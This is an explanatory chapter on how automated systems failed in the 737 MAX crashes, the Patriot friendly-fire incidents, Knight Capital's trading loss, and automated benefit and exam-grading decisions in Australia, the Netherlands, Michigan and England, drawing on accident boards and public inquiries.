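Airlines, armies and stockbrokers have relied on automation for decades. The flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Patriot missile system and the order router at the trading firm Knight Capital all follow rules written by engineers rather than learning from data. Automation had a long record of success in these fields, and people often took that record as evidence about a system that had since changed.

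In aviation the trust was well founded. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a worldwide five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of American and foreign experts that the US regulator assembled after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, to examine how it had approved the aircraft.

### How the 737 MAX came to push its own nose down

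On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and control software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down in response.

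The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different place, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, gives two more specific reasons: certification rules do not allow the controls to become lighter as an aircraft nears a stall, and pilots of older 737s would have needed simulator training if the MAX had felt very different.

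A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. A small vane on each side of the aircraft's nose measures this angle, called the angle of attack. If the angle became too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for use in tightening turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6° at a time. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5°. The stabiliser moved at 0.27° per second, so the original movement would have ended after a little over two seconds, while the new one could last more than nine. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within three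 seconds. The original movement would have ended by then, but under the new limit how far the nose went down depended on the pilot's response.

Boeing's safety testing did not account for this change. KNKT found that the company had simulated an unwanted movement of 0.6°, but never one of 2.5°. It also had not simulated a false vane reading, which would have set off other cockpit warnings as well. Boeing rated the fault as "major", the second of four levels of severity. Only the two higher levels, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", required a detailed analysis of the fault's possible causes, which could have shown that one bad vane was enough to cause it.

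The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS relied on one. A mechanic had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left vane the day before the crash, and the new one read about 21° higher than the right. Comparing the two readings would have exposed the fault, though not which vane was wrong, and the software could then have switched MCAS off. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as only a "minor" failure, so by its own assessment switching the system off would have done little harm.

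Boeing rated an MCAS fault as hazardous in some flight conditions, which limited its permitted probability to one in 10 million. The company met this limit partly by assuming a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, which allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that Boeing had taken the one-in-1,000 figure from guidance meant for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

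MCAS acted repeatedly because pilots reset it each time they used the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back. If the vane still read high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A pilot who fully undid each movement could keep the aircraft level, but partial corrections left an error that grew. For example, a pilot who took back 1.5° of every 2.5° would be 3° out after three activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would undo each movement.

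The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. A draft of the crew's operating manual described it, but the final version and the training did not. The FAA group that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of it. Earlier 737s displayed a message when the two vanes disagreed. On the MAX this message worked only if the airline had ordered an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked.

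### Two Lion Air crews with the same fault

The Indonesian investigators could compare the accident flight with one the evening before, when another crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft. On that flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran for about 96 minutes. An engineer had told the captain about the new vane. The captain compared the instruments, worked out that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving.

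After MCAS had moved the stabiliser three times, the captain recognised something like a runaway stabiliser, a fault whose procedure pilots memorise. He used the cut-out switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he later reconnected it, the nose-down movements returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and flew on to Jakarta.

Even this crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem. On both flights the captain did pull back on the column within about three seconds, as Boeing had expected. Boeing had also expected pilots to promptly use the trim switches to relieve the force on the column, but on the accident flight the captain first did so after MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The KNKT thought this understandable, since the pilots were reacting to a heavy column and had never heard of MCAS.

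The accident crew apparently did not know what had happened the night before. The previous captain had reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cut-out switches. The airline's duty manager treated the report as routine, although under Indonesian rules the earlier flight was a serious incident that required an investigation.

On the accident flight, the captain repeatedly countered MCAS, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trim he had been using. The first officer used too little. Near the end, the flight recorder registered a force of 103 pounds on the control column. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, and only briefly and with both hands.

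The two flights show that pilots could still control the aircraft if they chose the right procedure early enough. The crews differed in several ways, so it is unclear from two flights alone whether the third pilot, the briefing about the vane or something else made the difference.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this situation to the flight manual. The order left the design unchanged and relied on pilots to diagnose the fault under pressure. The Ethiopian crash followed four months later. When the FAA (2021) reviewed Boeing's redesign, it listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

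The KNKT listed nine contributing factors but no probable cause, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). This avoids the kind of argument that followed the Tempe report, but readers cannot tell from such a list which factor mattered most. The case for ranking the design first is that the same function contributed to a second crash, with another airline and another crew.

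### What the regulators took on trust

Under US rules, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the applicable standards, but it doesn't have to do so for the rest. This is sensible, since retesting unaffected parts would take effort away from the new ones. Some of the standards that applied to the MAX dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with how changes add up and interact.

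Boeing carried over assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would respond to a false reading from the angle-of-attack vane, and did not formally check them again for the 737 MAX. On the MAX, a false reading could also move the stabiliser, which it could not do on the earlier aircraft.

Boeing had also used a version of MCAS on a military tanker. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company argued to regulators that the system's success on the tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the MAX. But the two versions differed in important ways, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's technical staff should have been told that MCAS was new.

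The FAA was also poorly placed to notice. Like most aviation regulators, it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in this part of Boeing, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA first kept the safety documents for MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. The documents it did receive described MCAS in fragments, and Boeing had not updated some of them when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The review team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing this work. It believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

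### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them with fixed rules and can fire on them automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents within about ten days. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines these cases in *Machine Failing* (2024).

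The three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, but the risk per flight cannot be calculated without a count of the friendly aircraft that flew within range.

A Patriot battery identifies friendly aircraft partly by sending a coded radio signal and checking for the right reply. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that this function had performed poorly. The problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly.

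Operational tests had also shown that the Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. When several Patriot radars near one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. These "ghost tracks" were relevant to the loss of the F/A-18, but not to the other two incidents.

Automation left the crew to catch such mistakes. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a British inquiry that Ding quotes. They had little information they could use to overrule the system's classification, and they were fairly inexperienced and inclined to rely on it. Bainbridge had warned about putting operators in this position twenty years earlier. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would help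 only if they also got more time or a separate source of information about the target.

### Ding's explanation and its rivals

Researchers have usually explained military accidents like these by the complexity of the system or the culture of the organisation running it. The complexity explanation comes from Perrow. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies it to autonomous weapons. UNIDIR argues that these weapons will probably be complex and tightly coupled, so accidents are inevitable, and pairing machines with people will not be enough to prevent them. The cultural explanation draws on research into high-reliability organisations.

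Ding thinks both start too late, after the military has begun using the system, so he looks at how the military bought and developed the software. In the "waterfall" method, which Raytheon followed for the Patriot, developers fix the requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence. The soldiers who will use the system mostly give their views near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents because developers build confusing displays, fail to anticipate how soldiers will use the system, and leave known faults in place.

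If complexity caused the accidents, the triggers should have been new and unexpected. If operational culture caused them, better crews should have been able to prevent them. If Ding is right, the faults should have been predictable and should have originated in development. The ghost tracks fit the complexity explanation fairly well. However, the trouble identifying friendly aircraft was so well known that pilots feared flying near Patriots. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, given how little time and information they had.

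He finds a similar history in the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s an engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes themselves. The official investigation mentioned the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentioned the company that developed the system.

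For the Vincennes, Ding can also use a government audit of the system's testing. The auditors did their interviews before the accident, so the audit contains testimony that hindsight could not have influenced, which few accident studies have.

Ding's argument is a convincing reason to extend investigations back to the design stage, but it is less convincing as a ranking of causes. The developers had not corrected the known risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which supports his argument, but the Army had also left this risk out of operator training. The Army could have warned crews without new software, so that omission looks like a failure of the organisation using the system.

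Ding's comparison also leaves out waterfall systems that worked safely. Waterfall development was typical for military software, so one would expect to find it in systems that had accidents even if it did not cause them. Ding does make his test harder to pass by deliberately choosing accidents that other scholars had used to support the rival theories.

Ding's one contrasting case is the planning software for the 2021 evacuation from Kabul, which a US Air Force team had developed with frequent feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours. This is a single success over 17 days, and Ding acknowledges that a mistake in the planning software would have mattered less than one in a weapon. He also doubts that continuous updating would suit the control of nuclear weapons.

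### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of the router's servers kept sending child orders for parents that Knight had already filled. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

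Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the old function at the same time.

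A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked.

The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff from 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

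Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

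While trying to find the fault with the router still running, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often a good first response to a software failure, but here it made matters worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers and further orders now activated it.

Knight lost over $460 million. Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days, and other firms had to rescue it, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million settlement was its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

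Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system concerned and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders. Its compliance staff had listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

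The SEC suggested that a second technician could have prevented the losses by checking the installation. That is probably true, but such a check would have caught only installation mistakes. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have contained the damage whatever the cause. Knight knew how to build something similar, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically at a loss limit.

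The SEC's order is a settlement, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. It was written to establish which rules Knight had broken, so it is a very good source on which controls were missing, but it contains little about why capable people had left them out, such as whether they were short of time or money.

### Reuse, speed and the means of stopping

Ding's explanation does not extend to Knight, which changed its own software for its own use and installed it in stages over several days. No distant contractor or rigid waterfall process separated developers from users. Knight and Boeing shared a different weakness, which was that both reused something that had worked with the help of another part. Power Peg had worked when it had its counter, much as the Therac-25's older software had been safe behind hardware interlocks. A false vane reading had been less dangerous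 before MCAS could act on it. Before relying on a component's record, engineers should ask what else kept it safe and whether that protection is still there.

The Patriot fits this pattern only in part. Its rules for choosing targets did not adapt well to local threats, but tests and exercises had already exposed serious faults, so the Army had less excuse for trusting the system than Boeing had for trusting the vane.

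All three systems acted faster than people could work out what was wrong:

| System | What it did | Time people had or needed | What they had to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | moved the stabiliser for up to nine seconds, and could start again five seconds after a correction | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the crew that survived | that a stabiliser fault lay behind the heavy controls, amid several other warnings |
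| Patriot | presented a friendly aircraft as a threat | about one minute | that the classification was wrong |
| Knight's router | made about 1,500 trades a second | 45 minutes, after almost an hour and a half of unread emails | that old code was running on one server |

Knight's staff had by far the most time and still did not find the fault quickly enough. Slowing a machine down may therefore help little if people must diagnose a failure before they can stop it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With one, staff could have stopped the trading first and looked for the cause afterwards.

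Pilots of the 737 MAX could stop MCAS by switching off the electric trim, but they had to recognise the need to do so and act early. With the electric trim off, the crew has to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this gets harder as the aircraft flies faster and the stabiliser moves further out of position. The Boeing engineering simulator that the review team tried did not reproduce these forces, so pilots testing the procedure there could not have felt how hard it might be.

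A stop control is most useful when there is a safe state to return to. A broker can leave the market for an hour, and an airliner can fly without MCAS. Patriot crews had no equally safe choice, because holding fire can also kill. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because of a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. The Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

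## Public inquiries into automated decisions on benefits and exam grades

A wrong decision about a benefit is harder to notice than a plane crash, which is obvious at once and whose site investigators can usually reach within days. The decision arrives as a letter to one household, and the person who opens it may assume that the mistake is their own, so years can pass before anyone recognises a pattern.

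Automated benefit systems failed in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan. The Australian and Michigan systems followed fixed rules, while the Dutch one included a model that learned from past cases. In 2020, a statistical formula set exam grades across England. The results all came out on the same morning, and the pattern of failure was clear within hours.

### How inquiries differ from accident boards

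Accident boards investigate crashes to prevent more of them, and they rely heavily on companies to explain their own systems. Public inquiries and courts examine whether a system was legal and who was to blame for it. They rely more on their power to force ministers and officials to testify and hand over documents.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, issued 380 compulsory notices, received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Direct evidence of what had happened was scarce, with no equivalent of a car's sensor log, so the commission had to reconstruct events largely from emails and briefing papers.

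The inquiry also started late. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019, but the government did not set up the inquiry until August 2022, after an election had brought another party to power.

A court examines less than an inquiry does, because a judge rules only on the claims brought. If the two sides settle, the judge may never decide what happened.

### Robodebt and the averaged year

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government programme to recover overpaid benefits. Its software divided each person's yearly earnings from tax records evenly into fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Benefits in Australia depend on earnings in each fortnight, so the average is right only for someone with steady earnings.

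Suppose that a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and that she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100 that fortnight. Her employer's tax return lists her as employed for the whole year.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
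|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | nothing |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none | A$50 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The software calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. A 10% penalty could bring this to A$6,435.

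Errors like this one do not cancel out across the population, because people claim benefits when they are earning little. Averaging therefore tends to move income from the fortnights when they were working into those when they were claiming. An expert who reported to the Commission pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

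Officials had used income averaging before Robodebt, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. According to extracts from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officers had previously examined each file and could ask the employer for details before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the person had to go online and explain the discrepancy, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If they did not reply, or their explanation did not satisfy the department, the system averaged their income and raised the debt. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to the person, who often had to rely on payslips that nobody had told them to keep.

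An employee who spoke to a journalist in early 2017 also described ordinary software faults, such as counting the same income twice when the system misidentified an employer. The employee said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. Correcting the double counting would have reduced some debts, but the woman in the example would still have received her bill.

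### Ignored advice and later settlements

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. In late 2014 Social Services' own lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that mentioned that the law needed to change. By early March, the proposal on its way to Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

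The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

According to the Commission, the results of a pilot also implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging. Nobody had checked those debts individually, so this is not a measured error rate, but it was reason enough to stop and check some. Managers instead tracked completed reviews and expected savings. The scheme continued even after tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases. The Commission also reported that some people facing these debts had died by suicide, and that neither department reviewed the whole scheme in response.

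The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals cover debts that were unlawful but not necessarily false. Officials later recalculated some debts from other evidence, and in some cases the new figure was at least as high as the amount they had collected. The totals therefore do not show what proportion of people owed nothing.

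The government promised in 2020 to cancel the debts and refund the money, and it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. Justice Murphy approved that settlement in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful, remarking that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

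That was reasonable on the evidence he had. The Royal Commission then exposed thousands of documents that the government had not produced in the class action, and lawyers used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026, Beach (2026) approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The judge thought the case against the government had grown stronger for the years after 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known, but no trial tested the claim. Administrators expect to pay the last individually assessed claims by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

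The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is roughly the sum of the two settlements and the cancelled debts. The government had no right to collect those debts, so only part of that sum is a loss in the ordinary sense.

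Determining individual blame took longer still. The Commission had referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* found serious corrupt conduct by two of them and cleared the other four. One of the two had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The anti-corruption body did not refer either of them for prosecution, because criminal courts cannot admit key statements that its investigators had used their powers to obtain.

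### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance, calculates the final amount later and reclaims any excess. From 2011, under political pressure to stop fraud, the tax authority's benefits office became much stricter. Tens of thousands of parents and carers suffered as a result, many of them wrongly labelled as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

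Between April 2013 and November 2019, the office used a machine-learning model to decide which new or changed applications its staff should check. According to a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), staff gave the model thousands of past applications that they had judged correct or incorrect. The model identified features that distinguished the two groups, such as income, number of children, or the distance between home and nursery, and weighted them by how well they did so.

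Each month the model scored every pending application between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked only as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. They did not see the scores or know why the model had selected an application. This kept them from deferring to a high score, but also from noticing when the model had selected someone for a bad reason.

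One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. The office included this feature partly because a criminal gang had recently used people brought from Bulgaria to claim benefits, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from non-Dutch applicants. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated after tip-offs in 2017. Its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority first told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for checks. Nearly two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted the earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator later imposed fines of €2.75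 million for three violations involving nationality, according to papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

The office kept only features that helped predict mistakes, so citizenship must have had some predictive value at first. The regulator still found its use unlawful because a less intrusive method was available. Citizenship may partly have been a proxy for difficulty with Dutch forms, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the American healthcare model. Translated forms would have addressed that difficulty more directly than a fraud check. The ministry thinks clearer instructions and translations may partly explain why citizenship gradually lost its predictive value. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

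Removing citizenship would not necessarily have made the selection fair. Single parents, people with family incomes below €20,000 and people without Dutch nationality were all over-represented among the thousand highest scores for childcare. Low earners receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but the ministry accepted that bias might explain some of it too. The model also learned from cases it had selected, which can reinforce a bias because staff find mistakes only in the cases they check. The office added some randomly chosen cases over the years, which would have reduced this problem.

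### What turned a check into ruin

Under its strict reading of the law, the office could reclaim the entire benefit if a signature was missing or the parents had not paid their full share of the costs. For example, a low-income family with childcare costs of €15,000 a year would receive 96% of this, or €14,400, and have to pay the other €600 itself. If it paid only €500, the office could demand all €14,400 back. Had the office recalculated the benefit on the €14,900 actually paid for, it would have reclaimed €96. A high-earning family with the same costs and shortfall would have had to return only about €5,000, because it had received a smaller benefit.

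Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how staff could label someone a fraudster for even the smallest mistake. If a person with that label had to repay more than €3,000, the office assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and so refused to let them pay in instalments. The family in the example would have owed the full €14,400 immediately. The office also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep demanding repayment.

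The model influenced whom the office examined, and the law determined how much a family had to repay after a mistake. If the office had chosen applications at random under the same law, small mistakes would still have ruined families, though fewer of them would have been poor or without Dutch citizenship. If it had kept the model but applied a proportionate rule, those groups would still have unfairly faced more checks than others, but a check would usually have ended in a small correction. The combination was worse because the model picked out the same low-income families who had the most to repay.

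Sources disagree about what a high score did by itself. According to Amnesty International, the office immediately suspended payments to people the model had selected. The Ministerie van Financiën maintains that existing claimants kept receiving their original amount and that only the increase they had requested was delayed. New applicants could wait months for any money, and the ministry accepts that this could cause financial trouble.

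The model was also only one of several ways people were harmed. The office used it for provisional awards, not for checks after the end of the year. In separate investigations of organised fraud, staff looked up people's nationality themselves, which the regulator also found discriminatory. Amnesty International, whose report was about the model, does not attribute all the harm to it.

The Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), reached a similar conclusion about the law. It traced much of the suffering to bad choices in designing and applying legislation, some of them almost twenty years old. Unlike most inquiries, it deliberately put explaining why the failures happened ahead of assigning blame. It found that parliament had passed poor laws, that officials had acted unlawfully and that judges had known of distressing cases and ignored them. Although the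 report emphasises the law, it also found that risk-based checks had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Like Robodebt, it followed fixed rules and compared what claimants reported with what their employers reported. It went further than Robodebt because for almost two years it could find people guilty of fraud without any human involvement.

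A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' account as true because the case had not yet gone to trial. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as fraud. Many had stopped receiving benefits long before and no longer checked the online account where the agency put its messages.

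Michigan's MiDAS system was already averaging income two years before Robodebt began. It spread a person's earnings over all the weeks of a three-month period, so someone who lost a job halfway through and then truthfully reported no income appeared to be lying.

The penalty was up to four times the amount in dispute, plus interest. The state could take it from wages and tax refunds, and some people first heard of the accusation when the state took their money.

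The agency later reviewed its own decisions. In a first batch of 22,427 automatic findings, it overturned 20,965, or 93%. A wider review found that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so these figures don't show how many errors the employees prevented. But the 44% error rate suggests that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough.

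These percentages are shares of accusations, so they do not measure what share of all claimants MiDAS wrongly accused or how much real fraud it missed. A reversal did not always mean the person was entitled to all the money, since people can be overpaid because of an honest mistake. The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement the same year.

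The agency chose to treat silence as proof of fraud, so it would be unfair to call MiDAS a software failure. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two databases does not show what someone intended. Programmers could have implemented the rule perfectly and still have produced thousands of false accusations.

### England's grades in 2020

When Covid-19 closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled exams in England, including A-levels, which decide most university places. The education secretary directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Their grades would have given 38% of A-level entries an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019.

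Ofqual therefore used a formula based mainly on each school's past results. For each subject and grade, it worked roughly like this:

class's share = school's past share + *r* × (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for past students)

The two predictions came from students' results in earlier exams, mostly GCSEs, which they take at about 16. The number *r* was the proportion of this year's class with such results on record. Suppose 20% of a school's past students got at least an A in history. Based on earlier exams, the predicted share was 25% for those students and is 30% for this year's class. If everyone in the class has earlier results on record, *r* is 1 and the class's share is 20% + (30% − 25%) = 25%. In a class of 20, the top five students in the teacher's ranking get at least an A, and the sixth does not, however good her work has been. Ofqual then adjusted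 the results slightly to keep the national distribution in line.

The formula made little sense for very small classes. If a school has had four Latin students in three years and one got an A, its past share of 25% is mostly chance. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer, and a mixture of teachers' grades and the formula for classes of up to about 15. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that only students in smaller classes benefited from generous teachers. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the proportion of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools.

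When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Many of the teachers' grades were too high, so this figure is not an error rate. The formula worked well by the national standard that the government had set, since the overall distribution of grades was close to the previous year's and slightly more generous.

However, a formula can get the national average right and still give individual students the wrong grades. If it gives one student a B instead of an A and another an A instead of a B, the errors cancel out in the national figures, but the first student may still lose a university place. When Ofqual tested the formula by predicting 2019 grades, a substantial minority of students got the wrong grade. Even this test overstated the formula's accuracy, because it ranked students by their real exam marks, which no teacher could know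 in 2020.

Exam grades are unreliable too. In research Ofqual published in 2018, the chance that a student received the grade a senior examiner would have given ranged from 96% in mathematics to just over half in combined English language and literature. But students who take an exam can affect the result by what they write. In 2020, an outstanding student at a school with poor past results could not change those results or appeal on the ground that her grade did not reflect her ability. She could take an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most courses starting that year.

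After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual gave students the higher of their teachers' grade and the formula's. Ofqual's chair told members of parliament that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept the approach. The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the episode and concluded in 2021 that winning public confidence would always have been extremely difficult. The model worked as specified, but no formula could have determined how each student would have done in an exam that never took place.

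### Were these failures of AI?

Many people would say that Robodebt was not an AI failure. The lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was "not technically an AI system", although he thinks its lessons may still matter for AI regulation. The case for leaving AI out of it is quite strong. Anyone can divide a year's income by 26 by hand, and a debt calculated that way would be just as unlawful. Ministers and officials chose the rule, and some had read the warnings. Calling the result a technology failure might even help them by shifting the blame to a machine, the reverse of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a machine's failure.

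The Robodebt policy would have been wrong even without the software, but officers working by hand could not have applied it to 433,000 people. Before Robodebt, they reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year of data. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken them over forty years at that rate. Because each manual review took an officer's time, the department had a reason to focus on cases where a debt was likely. With automation, sending a wrong accusation took almost no staff time. Automation also removed the officers who might have noticed that someone had simply lost a job, and the Commission found that removing them was critical to achieving the predicted savings.

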